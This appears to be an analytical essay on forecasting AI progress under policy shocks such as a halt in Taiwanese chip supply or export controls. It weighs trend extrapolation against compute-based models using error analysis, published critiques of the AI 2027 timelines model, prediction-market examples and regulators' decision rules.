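A halt in chip supply would affect AI capabilities in a similar way to the compute freeze that the AI Futures Project simulated. In that simulation, the delay depended heavily on how close the Automated Coder milestone was when compute growth stopped.

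### Who would get the remaining chips

World totals don't show how a chip cutoff would affect individual companies, because the fastest-growing labs would fall furthest behind their plans. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If a company growing at OpenAI's rate got no new chips, after a year it would have 25% of the compute it had been on track to have, and after 20 months 10%.

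Leading labs could make up some of the shortfall by taking compute from other uses. Other companies own much of the world's AI compute and might rent it out at a high enough price. A lab could also shift its own compute from serving customers to research. Raising the research share from 30% to 60% would make up for about nine months of lost growth at the 2.5-fold rate, but the lab could do this only once and would lose revenue that pays for the research.

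Epoch AI expects that, even without a war, a chip shortage would raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users to smaller ones. In a deeper shortage, many people might lose access to the best models while the labs' research continued almost as before. Applying the 40% figure equally to both uses would therefore probably overstate the loss to research and understate the loss to everyday use.

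Armed forces would compete for the same chips, and governments could put military orders ahead of those from companies willing to pay more. The fighting could also reduce the number of chips already installed, a loss not included in the calculation. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres interrupted Amazon's cloud services.

### Whether America or China would lose more

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. The United States would therefore lose far more new chips than China if supply were interrupted. But its lead over China would not necessarily shrink, because China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute.

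As a rough illustration, suppose Taiwanese production had stopped at the end of 2025, when the American stock was about 8.7 times China's 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Suppose also that American factories had made nothing and Huawei had kept producing. If Chinese production is worth 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, the ratio would fall to 7.1 after 20 months. If it is worth 1.5 million, closer to what American officials reportedly believed, the ratio would fall to 3.8. Without the war, the ratio would have stayed at 8.7 if both stocks had grown at the same rate.

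*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives reasons to think that the United States could keep much of its lead. It would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, and it would still have TSMC's Arizona factories and Intel. China would probably gain little by capturing TSMC, because it would struggle to get the engineers to cooperate. However, Chinese chip factories might survive a war undamaged, especially if the war wasn't about AI.

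The post also describes a conflict that stops short of invasion. China might blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then demand looser export controls as part of a settlement. An American government that cared little about advanced AI might see looser controls as a minor concession. World chip production would then recover quickly, but more of the chips would go to China.

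## How much accuracy to give up for an answer to "what if"

Unlike a trend line, a compute model can estimate the effect of a blockade of Taiwan or a cap on training runs. But it also needs more assumptions, and mistakes in them can make its forecast worse when no such event happens. Someone choosing between the two has to weigh baseline error, which is how far a forecast misses when there is no policy or shock, against effect error, which is how far it misses the difference that a policy makes.

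A tool can predict the baseline well and a policy's effect badly, or the reverse. In the compute-driven world of the toy example, the trend fit had no baseline error, but its estimate of the policy's effect was off by 12 points. A model that predicts a milestone two years too late, both with and without an export control, has a large baseline error but no effect error.

### Errors that cancel

To forecast an effect, a modeller runs a compute model twice, with and without the policy, and subtracts. Suppose each run gives a date for some milestone, and each date is typically off by 15 months. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the variance of the error in the delay is

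15² + 15² − 2ρ × 15².

When ρ is 0.9, the variance is 45, so the typical error in the delay is √45, or about 6.7 months. That is less than half the 15-month error in either date.

| Correlation between the errors in the two dates | Typical error in the delay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2 months |
| 0.5 | 15 months |
| 0.9 | 6.7 months |
| 0.99 | 2.1 months |

A high correlation is plausible because the two runs share most of their inputs. If the modeller misjudges how capable AI must be to do all of a lab's coding, both dates move in the same direction. In a simulation that draws uncertain inputs at random, the modeller has to use the same draws for both runs, because with separate draws the simulated delays would vary more than either date.

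An error cancels completely only if it changes the forecasts with and without the policy by the same amount, which depends on what is being forecast. If a forecaster starts from a capability score that is 5 points too high, both forecast scores for 2029 are 5 points too high, and the difference between them is right. Errors in dates may not cancel. Suppose a milestone is 15 months away but the forecaster thinks it is 12. If a policy halves the pace of progress, the true wait becomes 30 months and the forecast wait becomes 24. The forecast delay is then 12 months instead of 15, which is the same three-month error as in the baseline.

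### Errors that don't cancel

An error in the elasticity of capability to compute directly distorts the forecast of the policy's effect, and an accurate baseline can hide the error. In the toy equation, a forecaster with the wrong value of b could get the baseline exactly right and still forecast twice the policy's true effect.

A wrong estimate of how much compute the policy removes or adds does the same kind of damage, as with the H200s.

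Simulations can't measure all of this. A correlation of 0.9 between two simulated dates reflects only the inputs that the modeller varied. If companies stockpile chips before a ban but the model leaves that out, the error affects only the run with the policy. The figure of 6.7 months is therefore optimistic.

### Why a less realistic model can forecast better

Leaving a real cause out of a model can improve its forecasts. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, splits a forecast's expected squared error into noise that nobody can predict, bias from using the wrong model, and variance from estimating the model with limited data. Dropping a variable adds bias but removes the variance that came from estimating its coefficient. In a straight-line model, dropping one variable improves forecasts on average if

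σ² > b² × S.

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and b is the variable's true coefficient. S is the sum of squares of the variable's movements that the other variables can't account for.

AI data can easily meet this condition. Suppose a forecaster has scores for 13 models, the number in Epoch AI's trend fit, with typical noise of 2 points. Each doubling of compute really adds 2.4 points, but compute has strayed from its trend by only about 0.2 of a doubling. S is then 13 × 0.2², or 0.52, and b² × S is 3.0. That is less than the noise variance of 4, so the forecaster would do better to use the date alone. This holds only while compute stays near its trend. If a policy takes away two doublings, leaving compute out makes the forecast 4.8 points too high.

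Past accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which model to use for policy. *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* (Hendry and Mizon, 2001) gives an example from Britain, where a 1984 law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. The amount people held in cash and these accounts rose by more than 40% in a couple of years. Economists' equations for the demand for money failed badly because they left out the new interest payments, while a crude rule that money would keep growing at its latest rate did not fail. But if the government had then considered raising income tax to hold down inflation, the crude rule would have given the same forecast with or without the increase.

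Hendry and Mizon also work out when an imperfect model's estimate of an effect is better than the zero implied by a trend. The estimate must have the right sign and be less than twice the true effect. The comparison of Meta's Llama models gave between 1.4 and 3.2 points per doubling of compute. A forecaster who uses 2.4 will be closer to the truth than one who uses zero if the true figure is above 1.2, as every figure in that range is.

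The condition is harder to meet for a policy that may do very little. If Chinese labs can make up for missing chips by distilling American models, the controls' effect on their scores could be close to zero. A forecast of several points would then be less accurate than assuming no effect.

### A rule for choosing between the tools

How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on four errors. The illustrative numbers below are mean squared errors, with the typical error in months in brackets.

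| | Trend fit | Compute model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline date | 81 (9 months) | 225 (15 months) |
| Delay caused by the policy | 324 (18 months) | 100 (10 months) |

A trend fit gives no usable estimate of the delay, so its user has to guess. The best guess is the average of the delays the user thinks possible, and the expected squared error is then their variance, here 324. If the average is 12 months, taking the trend fit's zero delay literally would raise the expected squared error by 12², to 468.

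The compute model's figure of 100 combines the 45 calculated earlier with another 55 for a wrong elasticity and other errors that don't cancel.

Let w be the importance of squared error in the effect relative to squared error in the baseline. The total cost of error is 81 + 324w with the trend fit and 225 + 100w with the compute model. Switching to the compute model adds 144 to the baseline error and takes 224 off the effect error, so it is worthwhile if

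w > 144/224, or about 0.64.

With these numbers, the compute model can be the better choice even for someone who cares somewhat more about the baseline than about the effect. That choice is sensitive to how well the compute model forecasts the effect.

| Compute model's squared error in the delay | Compute model is worth its cost if w is above |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 225 | 1.45 |
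| 324 or more | no value of w |

In the last row, the compute model is no better than guessing the effect and still has the worse baseline.

### A hospital and a regulator

The value of w depends on the decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The first needs to know whether it will rain. The second needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If X is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the gain from a little more X is

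dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X).

The first term on the right is the direct benefit of the decision, such as staying dry by carrying an umbrella. It depends on how much rain falls, so estimating it requires a prediction. The last factor is the decision's effect on the outcome, and estimating that requires causal knowledge. For an umbrella, this factor is zero because carrying one doesn't change how much rain falls.

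A hospital deciding how much to spend on defences against AI-assisted attacks has an umbrella problem. Its spending doesn't change what AI can do, so w is zero and the trend fit is the better choice, with an error of nine months against the compute model's 15. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that a forecast for this purpose needs only to be accurate, and its coefficients don't have to be causal. If China blockaded Taiwan, the hospital would have to reconsider this choice, because even its baseline forecast would then depend on the chip shortage.

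A regulator's choice of chip rule is much closer to a rain dance. Most of the rule's benefit would come through its effect on AI, so w is probably well above 0.64. The baseline still matters because the delay from a compute freeze depends heavily on how far away the milestone is.

Inaccurate forecasts can lead to harmful economic policy. *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2016) cites research on the US Federal Reserve, whose staff overpredicted output and inflation in 2007 and 2008. The researchers estimated that these errors led to a monetary shock of around 7 percentage points and reduced real growth by almost 1.5 points.

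Even for a regulator, an estimate of the effect is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose a rule is equally likely to delay a dangerous capability by 2 or 20 months, and its costs equal the benefit of 8 months of delay. Without a model, the regulator expects a delay of 11 months, so it adopts the rule and gains the equivalent of 3 months on average.

Suppose the regulator has a compute model that forecasts the correct case 80% of the time. The expected delay is 16.4 months after a forecast of 20 months, which is enough to justify the rule, but only 5.6 months after a forecast of 2 months, which is not. Adopting the rule only after the 20-month forecast raises the average gain from 3 to 4.2 months. If the rule cost the equivalent of only 3 months, the regulator would adopt it after either forecast, so the model would not change the decision.

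### How the baselines have done

Extrapolated trends have been inaccurate when the pace of progress changed. METR's 2019–2025 trend underestimated the reported time horizon for the end of 2026 by a little over one doubling, or a bit more than seven months of progress at the old pace. The line fitted to Epoch AI's data on non-reasoning models did much worse. It would have reached Claude Fable 5's June 2026 score about three years late.

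Compute models have also needed large revisions. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally gave a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. The error came at least partly from the inputs, which a user could check and replace, whereas a trend fit has no separate inputs to correct.

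The AI Futures Project moved its own dates in the other direction. The model behind its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but faster and cheaper. In December 2025 the project replaced that model with the AI Futures Model, which pushed the forecast date back by three to five years. The project listed the components of the five-year version of this change.

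| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller boost to research from AI that is not yet a superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to software progress | 1 year |

Most of this came from changes in the modelling, including the repair of a bug, and less from new evidence about AI.

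These revisions put a minimum on the models' errors, but they don't measure those errors directly because the milestone has not arrived. If two forecasts are five years apart, at least one is wrong by 30 months or more. If the typical baseline error were 30 months instead of 15, and the trend fit's error stayed at nine months, the threshold for w would rise from 0.64 to about 3.7.

It probably wouldn't stay there for such a distant milestone. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist extended METR's simple trend and found that it reaches a horizon of 1.5 months in 2031 and 10 years in 2035. Two forecasters had chosen those horizons as their thresholds for a superhuman coder. The choice of threshold alone moves the trend fit's date by four years, and both kinds of tool require that choice.

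Evidence from older technologies suggests that a model with inputs need not forecast worse than a trend. A comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites work by Nagy and colleagues on 62 technologies, which compared a rule in which costs fall with cumulative production against one in which they fall with time. The production rule did slightly better, but the two were close because production usually grew exponentially. Another commenter found the reverse for computer chips up to about 2010, with time fitting slightly better than cumulative investment. Neither comparison tests what happens when a government cuts the input.

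A missed date is also weak evidence about whether a model has the effect of compute right. Castle and colleagues use the example of Apollo 13, whose oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon. NASA's forecast of the landing time failed completely, as did the plan that depended on the landing, but Newton's laws were still correct, and NASA used them to bring the crew home. Similarly, a war that stopped chip production would make a compute model's baseline date wrong without showing that its elasticity was wrong.

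### No scores for the effects

These records all concern baselines. None of the capability effects forecast in the cases above has been scored, because nobody has frozen a leading lab's compute or paused frontier development, OpenAI's projected slowdown isn't due until about 2028, and few of the permitted H200s reached China. The nearest thing to a test is Epoch AI's forecast for the Strait of Hormuz, which was right about chip output. But that forecast covered how a shock would affect chip supply, not how compute affects capability.

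Even if a policy went ahead, scoring a forecast of its effect would require an estimate of what would have happened without it. The compute model's effect error of 100 therefore has less evidence behind it than any other number in the decision rule. A forecaster who wants a regulator to rely on a compute model should state that error and explain where it comes from.

### Too many parameters for the data

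titotal's main complaint about the *AI 2027* model was that the data could not support its complexity. METR's trend had 11 data points. titotal counted six parameters in a simplified version of the model, nine in the full version and about 14 in the version that the project's forecasters preferred.

Even curves with only three parameters can fit the same data almost equally well and give very different forecasts. titotal fitted two such curves to METR's data, and the difference in fit was negligible, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal advised people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI instead of relying on such forecasts.

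In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data. It paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Correcting the problems found by titotal and another critic, along with a few smaller fixes, moved the median forecast of one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029.

The project replied that simpler models are better, all else equal. But it said its forecasters would want to adjust for important missing factors anyway, and that putting a factor into the model is more transparent than adjusting for it by intuition. The project also supported robust plans, but argued that making them still requires probabilities. For example, someone deciding whether to go to law school has to consider how likely AI is to transform the job market before the degree pays off. Ignoring the question amounts to assuming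 that this won't happen soon.

Titotal's argument is strong as a criticism of the dates. With 11 data points and inputs that have risen together, extra parameters add a lot of variance and may remove little bias. A bug that moved the median by nine months would also have been easier to spot in a two-parameter line.

The argument is weaker against forecasts of policy effects. Leaving compute out of a model amounts to assuming that its elasticity is zero. Forecasting an effect may also require far fewer parameters than forecasting a date, as Marschak's Maxim implies. The slowdown from a tenfold compute cut, for example, depended mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much the cut reduces research effort. Both are uncertain, but a critic can examine two parameters much more easily than 14. Modellers could meet much of titotal's objection by publishing a small model of the effect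 alongside the large model of the date.

### Estimating effects from past restrictions

An analyst who finds compute models too speculative might prefer to measure the effects of earlier restrictions. If a government has already tried a policy, the analyst can compare affected developers with unaffected ones without a theory of how compute produces capability.

Small effects are hard to detect because there are few developers and their scores vary for many reasons. Suppose five developers lose access to some chips, five similar ones do not, and yearly gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index typically differ between developers by 5 points for other reasons. The comparison then has a standard error of 5 × √(2/5), or 3.2 points. In the earlier illustration, 890,000 H200s would have gained China about 1.3 points. For an effect of that size to be twice the standard error, each group would need about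 118 developers. A tenfold cut in training compute, at 2.4 points per doubling, would lower scores by 8 points, and ten developers might be enough to detect it.

Direct estimates are therefore most useful for large shocks. They also apply only to policies like the one already tried. A government that has restricted a tenth of a country's chips and is considering restricting half has to estimate how the effect grows with the size of the cut. To do that, it needs to know how capability depends on compute, and that relationship is the core of a compute model. Past restrictions may be more useful as data for estimating the relationship than as a replacement for it.

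### Asking forecasters and markets

Another option is to ask people what would happen if a policy went ahead. On a play-money prediction market, traders put the chance of a "yes" answer to *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* at 18%. The market cancels all bets if there is no war. If there is one, the market's creator plans to settle the question using a forecast date for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus, so the outcome would depend on what forecasters believed about the war's effect. One commenter objected that nobody could observe the world without the war.

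Prediction markets can avoid that problem by having traders forecast an observable outcome, once on the condition that a policy goes ahead and once on the condition that it doesn't. But the difference between the two prices may not equal the policy's effect, even if every trader is well informed.

For example, suppose China's AI sector is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without new export controls, its best model would score 190 in 2028 if the sector is strong and 180 if it is weak. New controls would lower the score by 4 points either way. The United States has an 80% chance of imposing them if the sector is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak.

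| | Controls imposed | No controls |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the sector is strong | 186 | 190 |
| Score if the sector is weak | 176 | 180 |
| Chance that the sector is strong, given the decision | 80% | 20% |
| Correct market forecast | 184 | 182 |

The market correctly forecasts a score 2 points higher with controls than without them, even though the controls reduce the score by 4 points. A government that mistook this difference for the effect of the controls would conclude that export controls help China.

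A government could remove the bias by promising to make the decision by lottery, but governments are unlikely to set export policy that way. A prediction market can reduce the bias by using a condition that is nearly random, such as whether a court strikes down a chip rule on a procedural point. Forecasters can also give their opinions of the causal effect. These opinions may be useful, especially from people who know the industry, but nobody can score them directly, and each forecaster has to rely on their own idea of how compute affects AI.

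### Adjusting a trend by judgement

The easiest substitute is to adjust the trend by hand. Judgement has a mixed record on baselines, at least at the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, distrusted the *AI 2027* model's date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder and chose 2030 instead, which Lifland later thought looked more accurate. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment in December 2025, moving the newer model's date for the Automated Coder a year later, to 2030. Four months after that, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028.

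A judgement about a policy's effect usually relies on an unwritten model of how compute affects AI progress. For example, an official who thinks that compute accounts for half of AI progress and that a rule would halve compute growth should expect progress to slow by a quarter. On Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, the two-year gain would be 21 points instead of 28.

Writing down this calculation takes almost no effort and lets others challenge the share of progress attributed to compute. If that share is between 25% and 75%, the two-year loss is between 3.5 and 10.5 points. That range may be precise enough for a decision that depends only on whether the loss is larger than about 2 points. An official who merely took "a few points" off the trend couldn't tell whether the estimate was precise enough for that decision.

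### Combining a trend with a modelled effect

A forecaster can also take the baseline from the trend fit and add the effect from the compute model, as Hendry and Mizon propose for economic forecasts. The effect is the difference between the compute model's runs with and without the policy. In the illustrative numbers, the weighted error becomes 81 + 100w, which is lower than either tool's for any w above zero. Averaging the two tools' forecasts would work less well, because the average keeps half of each one's bias. The combination removes only part of the trade-off, because an effect can depend on the baseline. For example, a nine-year delay calculated for a distant milestone can't sensibly be added to a trend line that reaches the milestone in 18 months. The forecaster would first have to adjust the compute model until its run without the policy matched the trend. The past trend may also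 include the effects of earlier export controls, so the forecaster has to avoid counting those again. If the elasticity is wrong, the combined forecast has the same error in the effect as the compute model alone.
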